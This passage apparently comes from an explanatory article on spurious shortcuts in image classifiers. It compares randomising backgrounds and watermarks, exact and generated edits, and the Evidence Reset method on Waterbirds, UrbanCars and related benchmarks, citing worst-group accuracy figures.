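Randomising the background makes the network misclassify the pictures in which only the object conflicts. It had classified them correctly because the matching background outweighed the object. Without that background, the object outweighs the car, although its strength is still 2.5. In general, removing a matching shortcut makes a correct prediction wrong when the margin was no larger than that shortcut's strength.

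Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcuts the network handles worst. In this model, that is always the combination in which every remaining shortcut conflicts with the label. Its margin is the core cue's strength minus the strengths of those shortcuts. Removing a shortcut takes away one of the subtracted terms, so worst-group accuracy can't fall, but it may not rise at once. In the table, it stays at zero until both shortcuts are gone. If the object had a strength of 0.5, randomising the background would be enough to raise it.

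The UrbanCars results agree with this. With labels for just one shortcut, both methods in the table lowered accuracy on one kind of picture. But accuracy when both shortcuts conflicted rose in all four cases, from about 28% with ordinary training to between 31% and 57%.

Alavi found the same pattern in the bird photographs with watermarks. Randomising the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a conflicting watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with a conflicting background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, to 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and to 98.2% with both randomised.

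The model is too simple to explain one result. For the cat and dog pictures with four added shortcuts, it predicts that removing a further shortcut will not affect accuracy on pictures whose conflicting shortcuts the training had already randomised. But accuracy on those pictures fell by 8.5 points on average, mostly when the last shortcut was removed. Some of the animals were hard to recognise, and a matching shortcut had been helping the network classify them correctly.

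Losing support and gaining weight can also happen together. The network that came to rely on the grating once the other three shortcuts were made random is closer to what Khani and Liang describe.

### Exact edits and generated edits

Alavi reports that randomising both UrbanCars shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0%, for the untreated network, to 94.1%. Accuracy on the usual mix of pictures fell only from 98.5% to 97.3%. This is the best evidence that a network can learn to rely on the core cue once the shortcuts stop being useful.

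That result depended on exact edits, which are rarely possible in real photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The generated results are averages over three complete runs.

| Dataset | Untreated | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 94.0 | 80.0 |
| Birds with watermarks | 66.5 | 98.2 | 78.9 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 94.1 | 72.0 |
| CelebA | 44.8 | not possible | 42.8 |

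The main problem was again that the generated edits often failed to change the shortcut. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted test edits changed the type of background, although not every edit was meant to. The UrbanCars result also varied a lot between runs, from 64.8% to 76.8%.

Edits that alter the object do a different kind of harm by teaching the network that the object is unreliable. If the core cue is otherwise always right and one remaining shortcut is right 90% of the time, the shortcut becomes the better guide once more than 10% of the edited pictures show the wrong object for their label. With no shortcuts left, the limit in Alavi's model is 50%.

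In practice, the limit can be much lower. When only the background was randomised in the bird photographs, 5% bad edits cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Only about a fifth of the birds were waterbirds. Alavi's formula gives a limit of 3% when corrected for this imbalance, but the correction came after the original prediction had failed.

### Deleting the cue from the test picture

One can also leave the trained classifier unchanged and delete the spurious cue from each picture before classifying it. Wang and Lu compare this with Evidence Reset, a correction inside the network. The figures are accuracy in per cent, averaged over ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. "Cue agrees" means the spurious cue in the picture matches the label.

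| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, cue agrees | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, cue agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8 | 98.1 | 47.7 | 98.3 |
| Cue deleted from picture | 85.7 | 93.0 | 63.8 | 90.7 |
| Reset at one fixed layer | 91.4 | 96.9 | 73.9 | 96.1 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8 | 97.2 | 77.3 | 96.5 |

Whether deleting the cue helps or hurts the classifier depends on whether the cue would have misled it or led it to the right answer. Some of the harm may also come from the edit itself, since the classifier may never have seen pictures like the edited ones.

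Evidence Reset leaves the input picture intact and replaces the network's internal values at the cue's location in an intermediate layer. A small added network selects the layer, and another estimates from the surroundings what the values would have been without the cue. Both learn from pairs of pictures with and without the cue. At test time, the method still needs a mask showing where the cue is.

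Choosing the layer separately for each picture accounts for only part of the improvement. On Waterbirds, a reset at one fixed layer improved worst-group accuracy by 5.7 points over deletion, and choosing the layer for each picture added another 2.4. Unlike simple deletion, the reset module is also trained to give the right label, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working inside the network.

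To decide where to intervene, Wang and Lu run the classifier on matched pictures with and without the cue. At each layer, they copy the values at the cue's location from the second run into the first and calculate

W = (logit drop after copying at this layer) / (logit drop after removing the cue from the picture)

A W near 1 means the copy undoes the cue's whole effect, and a W near 0 means it undoes almost none. "Lock-in" occurs when W falls below a threshold and stays there for several layers. Lock-in typically began around 60% of the way through the networks. By then, information about a lake may have spread to positions that show the bird, so replacing the values at the lake's original position no longer removes that information.

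The claim in their paper's title, that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", is easy to misread. Lock-in concerns edits made inside a network after its earlier layers have processed the cue. If the cue is missing from the input image, no layer receives it, so a classifier that keeps its label must be using something else.

Their choice of cues also limits what we can learn from the results about cues that back each other up. They keep a picture only if removing the cue alone lowers the logit of the predicted class by at least a set amount. In the max model, where either the duck or the water gives the full score, removing the water alone doesn't lower the score, so this rule would discard the picture. Evidence Reset may work well on the cues they tested, but the results don't show how it handles a shortcut that another cue backs up.
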